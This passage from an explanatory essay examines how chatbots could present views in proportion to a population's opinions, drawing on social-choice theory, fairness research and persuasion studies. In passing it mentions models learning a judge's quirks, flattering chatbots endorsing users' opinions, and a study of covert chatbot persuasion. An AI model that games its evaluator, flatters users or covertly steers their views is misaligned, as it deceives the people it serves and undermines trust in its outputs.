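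Dierking and colleagues tested a practical version in two preliminary runs. They rewarded a model for taking one side of a value dimension and set a target distribution of stances on a different dimension. One AI judge decided which questions were relevant to the target, and another rated the stance of each reply from 1 to 7. In the first run, the target concerned attitudes to hierarchy, and the KL divergence from it fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the target concerned individual choice and loyalty to the group, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because the model gave fewer neutral replies. In both runs, the model also moved toward the rewarded side of the other dimension.

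The method can therefore change the mix of views while training for something else, but the match was far from exact. The researchers also chose the targets themselves, as two-sided splits, rather than taking them from a survey. The same AI judge rated stances during training and measured the results, so a model that had learned the judge's quirks would appear to match the targets better than it did.

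### Matching each question or many questions together

The two theorems treat each question separately, but the runs pooled the replies to all the relevant questions. Suppose the target is an even split between individual choice and group loyalty. A model could favor individual choice in every reply about travel and group loyalty in every reply about family. If the two topics come up equally often, the model meets the pooled target, yet everyone who asks about travel hears the same side.

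If all the questions have the same target, matching it on every question guarantees a match on the pool, but the reverse is not true. Pooling also takes fewer replies per question. Dierking and colleagues drew eight per question and kept a running tally across questions, whereas estimating the shares for a single question takes many replies to that question.

They consider the pooled target "arguably the more natural" one for deployment, because a model matched on each question changes its stance when someone repeats a request. A pooled model can keep the same stance. But the pooled target doesn't determine which side the model takes on each question, so that depends on the starting model and the rewards. The model could recommend less immigration to everyone and balance this by leaning the opposite way on other issues.

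A model that simulates a survey must match the population on each question, because researchers read the results question by question. The definition of distributional pluralism given at the start also applies to each question separately. By contrast, a developer who pools questions promises that, over many conversations, users will encounter each perspective about as often as the target requires.

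### Combining models of different communities

A developer can also build the mix from separate models. In the approach of Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, several small models, each trained on text from one community, write comments on a question. A larger model reads each comment separately and computes its probabilities for the possible answers. A program then averages these distributions:

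d = Σ wᵢ × dᵢ

where dᵢ is the distribution after reading community i's comment and wᵢ is that community's share of the population. If a community with 40% of the population leads to a 70% probability of "yes", and one with 60% leads to a 20% probability, the combined model answers "yes" 40% of the time. To write an Overton answer, the larger model instead reads all the comments together and summarizes them.

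Feng and colleagues trained six community models on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. On survey questions from many countries, the combined system's answers were on average 14.9% closer to each country's real distribution of answers. On moral dilemmas, its distance from the target was on average 16.1% lower than that of the best alternative. The researchers set the dilemma targets by assuming full agreement on clear cases and an even split on ambiguous ones, rather than by using survey results.

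The design lets a developer add a missing community without retraining the larger model. But as Jo points out, it assumes that each small model represents its community well, which is hard to test. A model trained on left-wing newspapers, for example, may not answer a survey question as left-wing voters would, and accurate population weights would not correct that error.

### Asking the model for a distribution

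Verbalized sampling needs no training. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for, say, five possible replies, each with a probability. A program can then pick one at random using those probabilities, so the model only has to describe the range. The user can also ask for unlikely replies, such as those with a probability below 10%. Zhang and colleagues argue that this works because a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. When the request is for a distribution of jokes instead of a single joke, the most typical response is a varied list instead of a familiar joke.

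In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in meaning as asking for one reply at a time. Human raters also found the results more varied, but for jokes most of the gain came from asking for a list. On a diversity scale from 1 to 4, they gave single requests 1.83, lists without probabilities 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, in the same order.

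Making a model's replies more varied does not necessarily put them in the right proportions. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state. When asked directly, the models kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead gave a probability distribution over states, its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text (KL divergence of 0.12). The model described a spread of answers much better than models produced one by answering directly.

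This test compared the model's output with text rather than people's views. If a model's stated shares follow how often writers express each opinion, they will overrepresent people who write a lot. In a second test, which used human data, models played people deciding how much to donate to a charity. Verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to that of the real participants. GPT-4.1 with this method did about as well as a smaller model trained on the human conversations.

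*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with the distributions that models state. The researchers asked nine open models for the probabilities that a described traveler would fly to each of 300 American airports, and ran similar tests with restaurants and products. When they repeated a question, a model's most likely choices settled quickly. But different models gave very different distributions, even within the same family. Between Llama models of different sizes, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. Changing details of the prompt, such as the traveler's characteristics, moved one model's distribution by only 0.13 to 0.33.

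Huang and colleagues did not compare the models with real travelers, so their results do not show which model, if any, was right. But models that disagree this much cannot all describe the same population accurately, and a model that gives the same shares every time may be repeating the same error. A developer who draws replies from a model's stated distribution therefore needs to check that distribution against survey data.

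## Arguments for and against choosing a view by lottery

When a model's sampled answers match the spread of views in a survey, each answer is in effect the view of one respondent drawn at random. Voting theorists use the term random dictatorship for an election decided by one randomly drawn ballot. Many of the arguments about it also apply to sampled answers, although a chatbot makes a new draw for each person who asks, whereas an election makes one draw that binds everyone.

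### Why nobody gains by lying on the ballot

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn ranked ballots into a probability of winning for each option. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a lottery they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Random dictatorship is strategy-proof. A ballot has an effect only if the program draws it, and its first choice then wins, so a voter has no reason to put anything but their real favorite first.

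Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of rules that either let only one voter affect the result or let only two fixed options win. A rule of the second type might pick one of its two options even when everyone prefers a third. If there are at least three options and the rule must never pick one that everyone ranks below another, only mixtures of dictatorships remain. If every voter must also have the same chance of being the dictator, the only possible rule is random dictatorship.

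Gibbard called such schemes "unattractive" and took the theorem to show how much a community must give up to rule out strategic voting. For example, Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee that an option wins whenever it would beat each of the others in a two-way vote.

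Survey respondents or raters might misreport their views if they knew that their answers would shape what a chatbot tells millions of people. Even a small change to the lottery can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose 45 of 100 people favor A, 40 favor B and 15 favor C, and a model samples one-word answers at a temperature of 0.5. The model then answers A, B or C with probabilities of 53%, 42% and 6%. A supporter of C who values C at 1, B at 0.9 and A at 0 can raise their expected value from 0.432 to 0.438 by claiming to favor B. At a temperature of 1, where the probabilities match each view's share of support, the same lie lowers it from 0.510 to 0.509.

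### Fairness to people who always lose

In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders (2010) defends the same rule, which he calls lottery voting. He argues that democracy requires decisions to respond to what people want, and that political equality requires everyone to have an equal chance of influence. Lottery voting meets both requirements without majority rule.

In one of his examples, three-quarters of a society care only about cost and one-quarter will pay for beauty. The society faces four decisions on matters such as street cleaning and tree planting. Majority rule gives the larger group all four. Tossing a coin each time would give the smaller group two on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Lottery voting gives the smaller group one on average.

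Giving each group a fair share of decisions, in proportion to its size, lowers the total number of times people get their way. If five people outvote three on eight decisions, the five each get their way eight times, for a total of 40, and the three never do. If the larger group instead made five of the decisions and the smaller group made three, the total would be 5 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 34, but everyone would get their way sometimes.

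Saunders limits the argument to conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible and the same people would otherwise always lose. Where majorities shift from issue to issue, he thinks majority rule may well be better because it satisfies more people. American opinion on the level of immigration shifted a great deal between 2024 and 2026, so it is a weak case for a lottery by this standard. A small religious community is a better case because it may be outnumbered on many questions at once, and a chatbot that always gave the most common view would never state the community's position on them.

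### A 60/40 example

Suppose 60 of 100 people hold one view and 40 hold another. Each person values a reply that states their own view at 1, a reply that states the other view at 0, and a compromise at c, which is between 0 and 1.

| Reply | Larger group | Smaller group | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority view | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Lottery (expected) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Compromise | c | c | c |

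The lottery's average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and it is always lower than the majority view's. For the same reason, a sampled answer to a factual question is less accurate than the most likely answer. The compromise has the highest average if c is above 0.6. For the worse-off group, the compromise is best if c is above 0.4, and the lottery is best if c is below 0.4.

The lottery is therefore the best choice only for someone who cares most about the worse-off group, and only when the compromise is poor. Some compromises are poor. Saunders points out that people may want either no spending on a project or enough to do it properly, so half the money would please nobody. If c is between 0.4 and 0.52, the lottery has the higher average but the compromise is better for the smaller group. Above 0.52 the compromise is better on both measures, and above 0.6 everyone prefers it to the lottery.

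Gibbard used a case like the last one to prove that, with three or more options, a strategy-proof rule that never leaves everyone preferring a different lottery must make one fixed person the dictator.

The values of 0.6 and 0.4 are expected values. If one draw decided the answer for everyone, one group would get 1 and the other 0. With a separate draw for each asker, about 52 of the 100 people would read their own view (36 from the larger group and 16 from the smaller), and 48 would read the other view (24 from each group).

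All these figures depend on the assumption that people benefit from reading what they already think. If that were the only benefit, the best chatbot would repeat each person's opinion back to them. Everyone would then get a value of 1, but the chatbot would be flattering them. Someone who wants advice may gain more from an argument they had not considered.

### A lottery that encourages compromise

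The example treats the compromise as given, but a voting rule can also affect whether people look for one. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) uses a lottery to encourage people to look for compromises. The paper is about how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. The approach, which Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006, imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates trade votes, propose new options and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting.

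In the 60/40 example, the larger group has no reason to accept anything less than 1 under majority rule. Under proportional chances voting, that group expects only 0.6 without a deal, so both groups gain from a compromise worth 0.7 to each.

Newberry and Ord illustrate the method with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% confidence in a theory that counts only human welfare and recommends the pie, which she would enjoy most. She has 30% in one that counts the welfare of pigs but not clams and recommends the linguine, and 10% in one that counts all animals and recommends the curry. The remaining 20% is in a rule against eating pork, which permits both the linguine and the curry. If Kira followed the theory she finds most credible, she would choose the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would choose the linguine,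 at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

Saunders discusses the opposite worry, that a lottery encourages extreme demands because a group with a chance of getting everything has no reason to accept half. Whether this happens depends on whether people keep agreements to vote for a compromise. If the compromise is worth 0.7 to everyone, all 100 people do better by all voting for it than by each voting for their own view. But a single voter who breaks the agreement does slightly better still, because their ballot, if drawn, gives them 1 instead of 0.7. The lottery is strategy-proof, so voters always do best by voting for their first choice, even if they promised to vote for the compromise. Saunders suggests public voting, so that each side can check whether the other kept its promise.

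In Newberry and Ord's proposal, delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes then wins, because a real lottery could select an option that almost everyone rejects. A chatbot that samples from a survey instead picks a view at random, without any bargaining. The parliamentary argument therefore supports a consensus answer reached through such bargaining more than it supports a sampled one.

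A developer can divide a chatbot's many replies among different views in proportion to its confidence in each, which a parliament cannot do with a single law. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a similar approach to charity in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, where donors split their money among charities in proportion to their confidence in the moral theories that recommend each one.

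### Estimating the shares from comparisons

To draw ballots fairly, a developer needs to know everyone's first choice, but preference training usually collects only comparisons between two replies. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, studied how close a model can come to random dictatorship with such data. They use four axioms, meaning conditions that a good rule should satisfy:

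- **Monotonicity:** moving an option up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule favors it too.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** the probability of each option is at least α times the share of people who rank it first, where α is above 0 and at most 1.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group that makes up a share w of the population cannot, by misreporting its preferences, raise the probability of its favorite above γ₁ × w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

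Random dictatorship satisfies all four, with α = 1 and γ₁ = 1, so a group can never get more than its true share. RLHF without a KL penalty satisfies only the first two, because it assigns all the probability to one option even when another is almost as popular.

No method can recover random dictatorship from two-way comparisons alone. Suppose half the people in one town rank more immigration first, the present level second and less immigration third, and the other half have the reverse ranking. In a second town, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every two-way comparison splits 50/50 in both towns, so the data are identical, even though the present level is nobody's first choice in the first town and the first choice of a third of people in the second.

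Kim and colleagues therefore work with upper limits. If only 40% of people prefer A to B, then at most 40% can rank A first. The limit for each option, u, is its worst result against any other option, and the model gives option i the probability

π(i) = u(i) ÷ (sum of u over all options)

With two options, this method reproduces the shares exactly, so a 60/40 split gives 60% and 40%. In both towns it gives each level of immigration a third, which is right for the second town and wrong for the first. Like preference matching, it also wrongly gives 43% to the noncommittal reply that only 20% of raters like best, because that reply's limit is 0.6 and the other two limits are 0.4 each.

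The method satisfies all four axioms, but its guarantees are weaker than random dictatorship's. Its manipulation bounds, γ₁ and γ₂, are both ½, which guarantees only that a group with a fifth of the population cannot raise its favorite option's share above 60% by misreporting its preferences. Kim and colleagues also proved that proportional alignment conflicts with always choosing the option that beats every other in two-way votes. They added a setting that gradually shifts the model from proportional shares toward that option.

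In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred the film chosen by standard training to a random one 78% of the time, but its α was 0 because some people's favorites were never chosen. With the most proportional version of the new method, people preferred the chosen film only 60% of the time, but α was 0.49, meaning that every film was chosen at least about half as often as people ranked it first.

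The results for language models are weaker. On artificial questions about favorite colors, a small model trained for proportionality had an α of 0.09, so at least one color appeared less than a tenth as often as it should have. A standard method that learns directly from comparisons had an α of 0.00. On more realistic requests, where GPT-4.1 made the comparisons, α rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for differences in style but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for differences in expertise.

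### Fair shares in restored photographs

The choice between the most likely answer and a sample also mattered in a dispute about fairness in image restoration. PULSE, a program that turns pixelated faces into sharp ones, produced a white man's face from a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama. Critics blamed unrepresentative training data. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) agree that such data are biased, but show that a program designed for accuracy can make the bias worse.

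Suppose 80% of the animals in a set of photographs are dogs and 20% are cats, and the blur is so strong that a photograph of a cat is at most twice as likely as a photograph of a dog to produce any particular blurred picture. For every blurred picture, the probability that the original showed a dog is then at least 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two-thirds, so the most accurate program returns a dog every time.

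Jalal and colleagues define four kinds of fairness. In their definitions, x* is the original image, x̂ is the restored image, y is the degraded image and cᵢ is a group.

- **Representation demographic parity:** Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | x* ∈ cᵢ) is the same for every group i. Members of each group are equally likely to come out as members of that group.
- **Proportional representation:** Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ) = Pr(x* ∈ cᵢ) for every i. Each group has the same share of the outputs as of the originals.
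- **Conditional proportional representation:** Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | y) = Pr(x* ∈ cᵢ | y) for every i and, with probability 1, for every y. The shares also match among all the originals that could have produced the same degraded picture.
- **Symmetric pairwise error:** Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ, x* ∈ cⱼ) = Pr(x̂ ∈ cⱼ, x* ∈ cᵢ) for every i and j. As many members of group i come out as group j as the reverse.

Posterior sampling satisfies the last three because, once y is known, the original and the sample are independent draws from the same distribution. Jalal and colleagues proved that it is the only method that achieves conditional proportional representation "obliviously", meaning for every possible way of dividing people into groups, without knowing the groups in advance. This matters because people disagree about categories, such as whether to count South Asians separately from other Asians.

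Demographic parity conflicts with proportional representation whenever one group is a majority and the degraded pictures do not always distinguish it from the others. In the 60/40 example, a model that knows nothing about the asker can give members of both groups the same chance of reading their own view only by choosing between the views with a fair coin. But it would then state the minority view half the time instead of 40% of the time. The lottery states each view in proportion to its group's size, and its errors are symmetric, with 24 people in each group reading the other group's view. It fails demographic parity because those 24 are 40% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller.

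Jalal and colleagues found the same inequality when they used an image generator to restore pictures of 125 cats and 500 dogs from 8 × 8 pixel versions. The generator had been trained on pictures of cats and dogs in the same proportions.

| Method | Cats restored as dogs | Dogs restored as cats | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 101 (81%) | 10 (2%) | 111 |
| Posterior sampling | 70 (56%) | 59 (12%) | 129 |

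Sampling spread the errors much more evenly but produced 18 more in total, and a cat was still far more likely than a dog to come out as the wrong animal. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that when there are two groups, members of the minority are always more likely to come out as the wrong group. They add that their definitions ignore image quality, and that proportional treatment conflicts with the view that historically oppressed minorities should get particular attention.

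For opinions, y corresponds to the question plus anything the asker has revealed, so matching the whole population is not enough. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that chooses A 20% of the time when speaking for the first group and 80% of the time when speaking for the second still chooses A half the time overall, as the population does. It misrepresents both groups, so it has proportional representation but not conditional proportional representation.

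### One asker, one view

Someone who asks whether immigration should fall and reads "Yes, cut it" learns nothing about why others disagree, and cannot tell that a neighbor got the opposite answer. Saunders answers a related objection to lottery voting by arguing that the procedure itself is fair, since a group that is unlucky many times in a row still had a fair chance each time. This is reasonable for voters who know the rule, but a chatbot user who doesn't know about the draw may take the reply for the model's considered judgment. The model could add that about three in ten Americans hold this view and that others disagree, which would bring the reply closer to an Overton answer.

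Another remedy is to ask again. Jalal and colleagues see an advantage of sampling in that users who dislike a restored face can rerun the program until it produces one that represents them. That works for a portrait because people know what they look like, but people who repeat a question until they like the advice learn only what they wanted to hear. Saunders sees a similar danger in politics and suggests protecting each decision for a set period, so that the losers cannot immediately seek another draw.

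Lotteries are harder to defend when it comes to consistency between users. Two people in the same situation may ask whether to move a frail parent into a care home and get opposite advice only because of a random number. A supporter of lotteries can reply that both had the same chances, but that reply is most convincing when people compete for something that can't be divided. Saunders himself presents proportional chances as an approximation for cases where proportional outcomes are impossible. A model can give both people both views by adding a few sentences, so the fairness argument is much weaker for advice than for laws.

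Sampled answers can also contradict one another across questions. Saunders points out that majority rule has the same problem. Suppose a government can afford any two of lower taxes, more spending on education and more spending on defense, but not all three. A different majority may still favor each one. A chatbot could avoid contradictions by drawing one survey respondent for each user and basing every answer on that person's responses. Across users, each view would still appear as often as it does among respondents, and each user would get a coherent set of answers. But that user would get one stranger's political views on every subject, possibly for years.

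### Harmful, false and popular views

If 2% of a population hold a harmful view, a model that samples views in proportion to the population will state that view to about 20,000 of every million people it answers. Saunders offers two safeguards against extremists in lottery voting. Courts can strike out options that violate people's rights, and the lottery can exclude any option with less than, say, 10% of the vote. If opinion split 55/40/5, a 10% threshold would remove the smallest group's view and raise the chances of the other two to 58% and 42%.

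For a chatbot, a threshold for public support would exclude a small religion's harmless customs along with the ideas of cranks, and would keep a false belief held by 30% of the public. A filter based on content could do better, but a developer would have to judge which views may enter the lottery. This would reduce the lottery's appeal, which is partly that nobody has to judge between views.

Popularity is also poor evidence of truth, and a lottery makes poor use of that evidence. Condorcet's jury theorem applies when voters judge a question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 such voters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, while a randomly drawn ballot is right 60% of the time. Saunders accepts that lottery voting does not suit purely factual disputes.

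On questions of value, the objection applies equally to the majority view. A policy can be unjust even if 60% of people favor it, and giving everyone the majority's view does not change that. Saunders adds that if a quarter of people remain unpersuaded by an argument after a debate, the argument may not be decisive, especially if their interests differ from the majority's.

### One answer given to millions

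A single adviser who always recommends the same side has little effect on a country's opinions, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might have much more. Switching to another chatbot may not help if different models give similar answers. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that a persistent lack of diversity in models' output could reduce people's ability to interpret their own experience and imagine alternatives. Minorities would suffer most, but everyone else would also lose ideas that tend to come from the margins. This is a position paper, and its experiment measures gender bias in one model's stories rather than changes in readers.

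A lottery could prevent the narrowing. Suppose opinion is split 60/40, everyone asks the same question 50 times, and each reply persuades 1% of the readers who disagree with it. If every reply states the majority view, the smaller group shrinks from 40% to about 24% of the population. If the replies follow the 60/40 split, the smaller group stays at 40% on average because, as another case of symmetric pairwise error, equal numbers of people change their minds in each direction.

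Consensus answers can also be unstable. Kim and colleagues note that when two groups are almost equal, a tiny shift in preferences switches the output of standard methods entirely from one view to the other. In Gallup's 2026 poll, "present level" led "more" by less than the margin of error, so a model that gave everyone the most common view might have picked the wrong one. A lottery based on the same data would have given each view a probability that was off by only a few percentage points.

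The argument from scale is stronger the more chatbots change minds, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with several voices, cites work by Schoenegger and colleagues in which chatbots often swayed political opinions more than professional debaters who had a financial incentive to persuade. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots instructed to persuade them from a political standpoint, and their attitudes shifted significantly. People with moderate views seemed the easiest to convince, while some with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them.

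Effects in ordinary use may be far smaller. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks, their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Many people avoid political content when they have the choice, which limits a chatbot's opportunities to persuade them. The paper cites figures showing that about 5.75% of conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

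A shift of 0.034 standard deviations is tiny for one person, but it could decide a close referendum if a chatbot moved everyone that far in the same direction. If attitudes follow a normal distribution and the public is evenly divided, about 1.4% of people would cross the midpoint. However, the chatbot in the experiment pushed each user away from their own view, and it was trying to persuade them, unlike a chatbot that gives a bland consensus answer.

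Chatbots can also widen disagreements between people. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* reports that flattering chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more often than other people do, and warns that this can entrench beliefs.

Two experiments suggest that hearing an unexpected view can help. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue with a GPT-4.1 chatbot assigned a party identity and a position. Conversations that defied partisan expectations reduced polarization. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a bot could widen a debate even when participants knew it was an AI. In both experiments, the designers chose what the bots would contribute, so neither effect requires a lottery.

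These experiments measured persuasion, polarization or the range of arguments in a discussion. None compared a population that always received one answer with a population that received sampled answers, so the narrowing of opinion that a lottery is supposed to prevent is still a prediction.

An Overton answer would also avoid pushing everyone the same way, but it might still change how many people hold each view. Suppose opinion is split 60/40, and each reply argues both sides equally well and persuades 1% of each group to switch. The larger group then loses more people than it gains, and after 50 replies the smaller group has grown from 40% to about 46%. Real readers may not respond so mechanically, and two opposing arguments in one reply may cancel out. If they did respond this way, only the lottery would preserve the 60/40 split, but the Overton answer would still show every reader the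 reasons on both sides.
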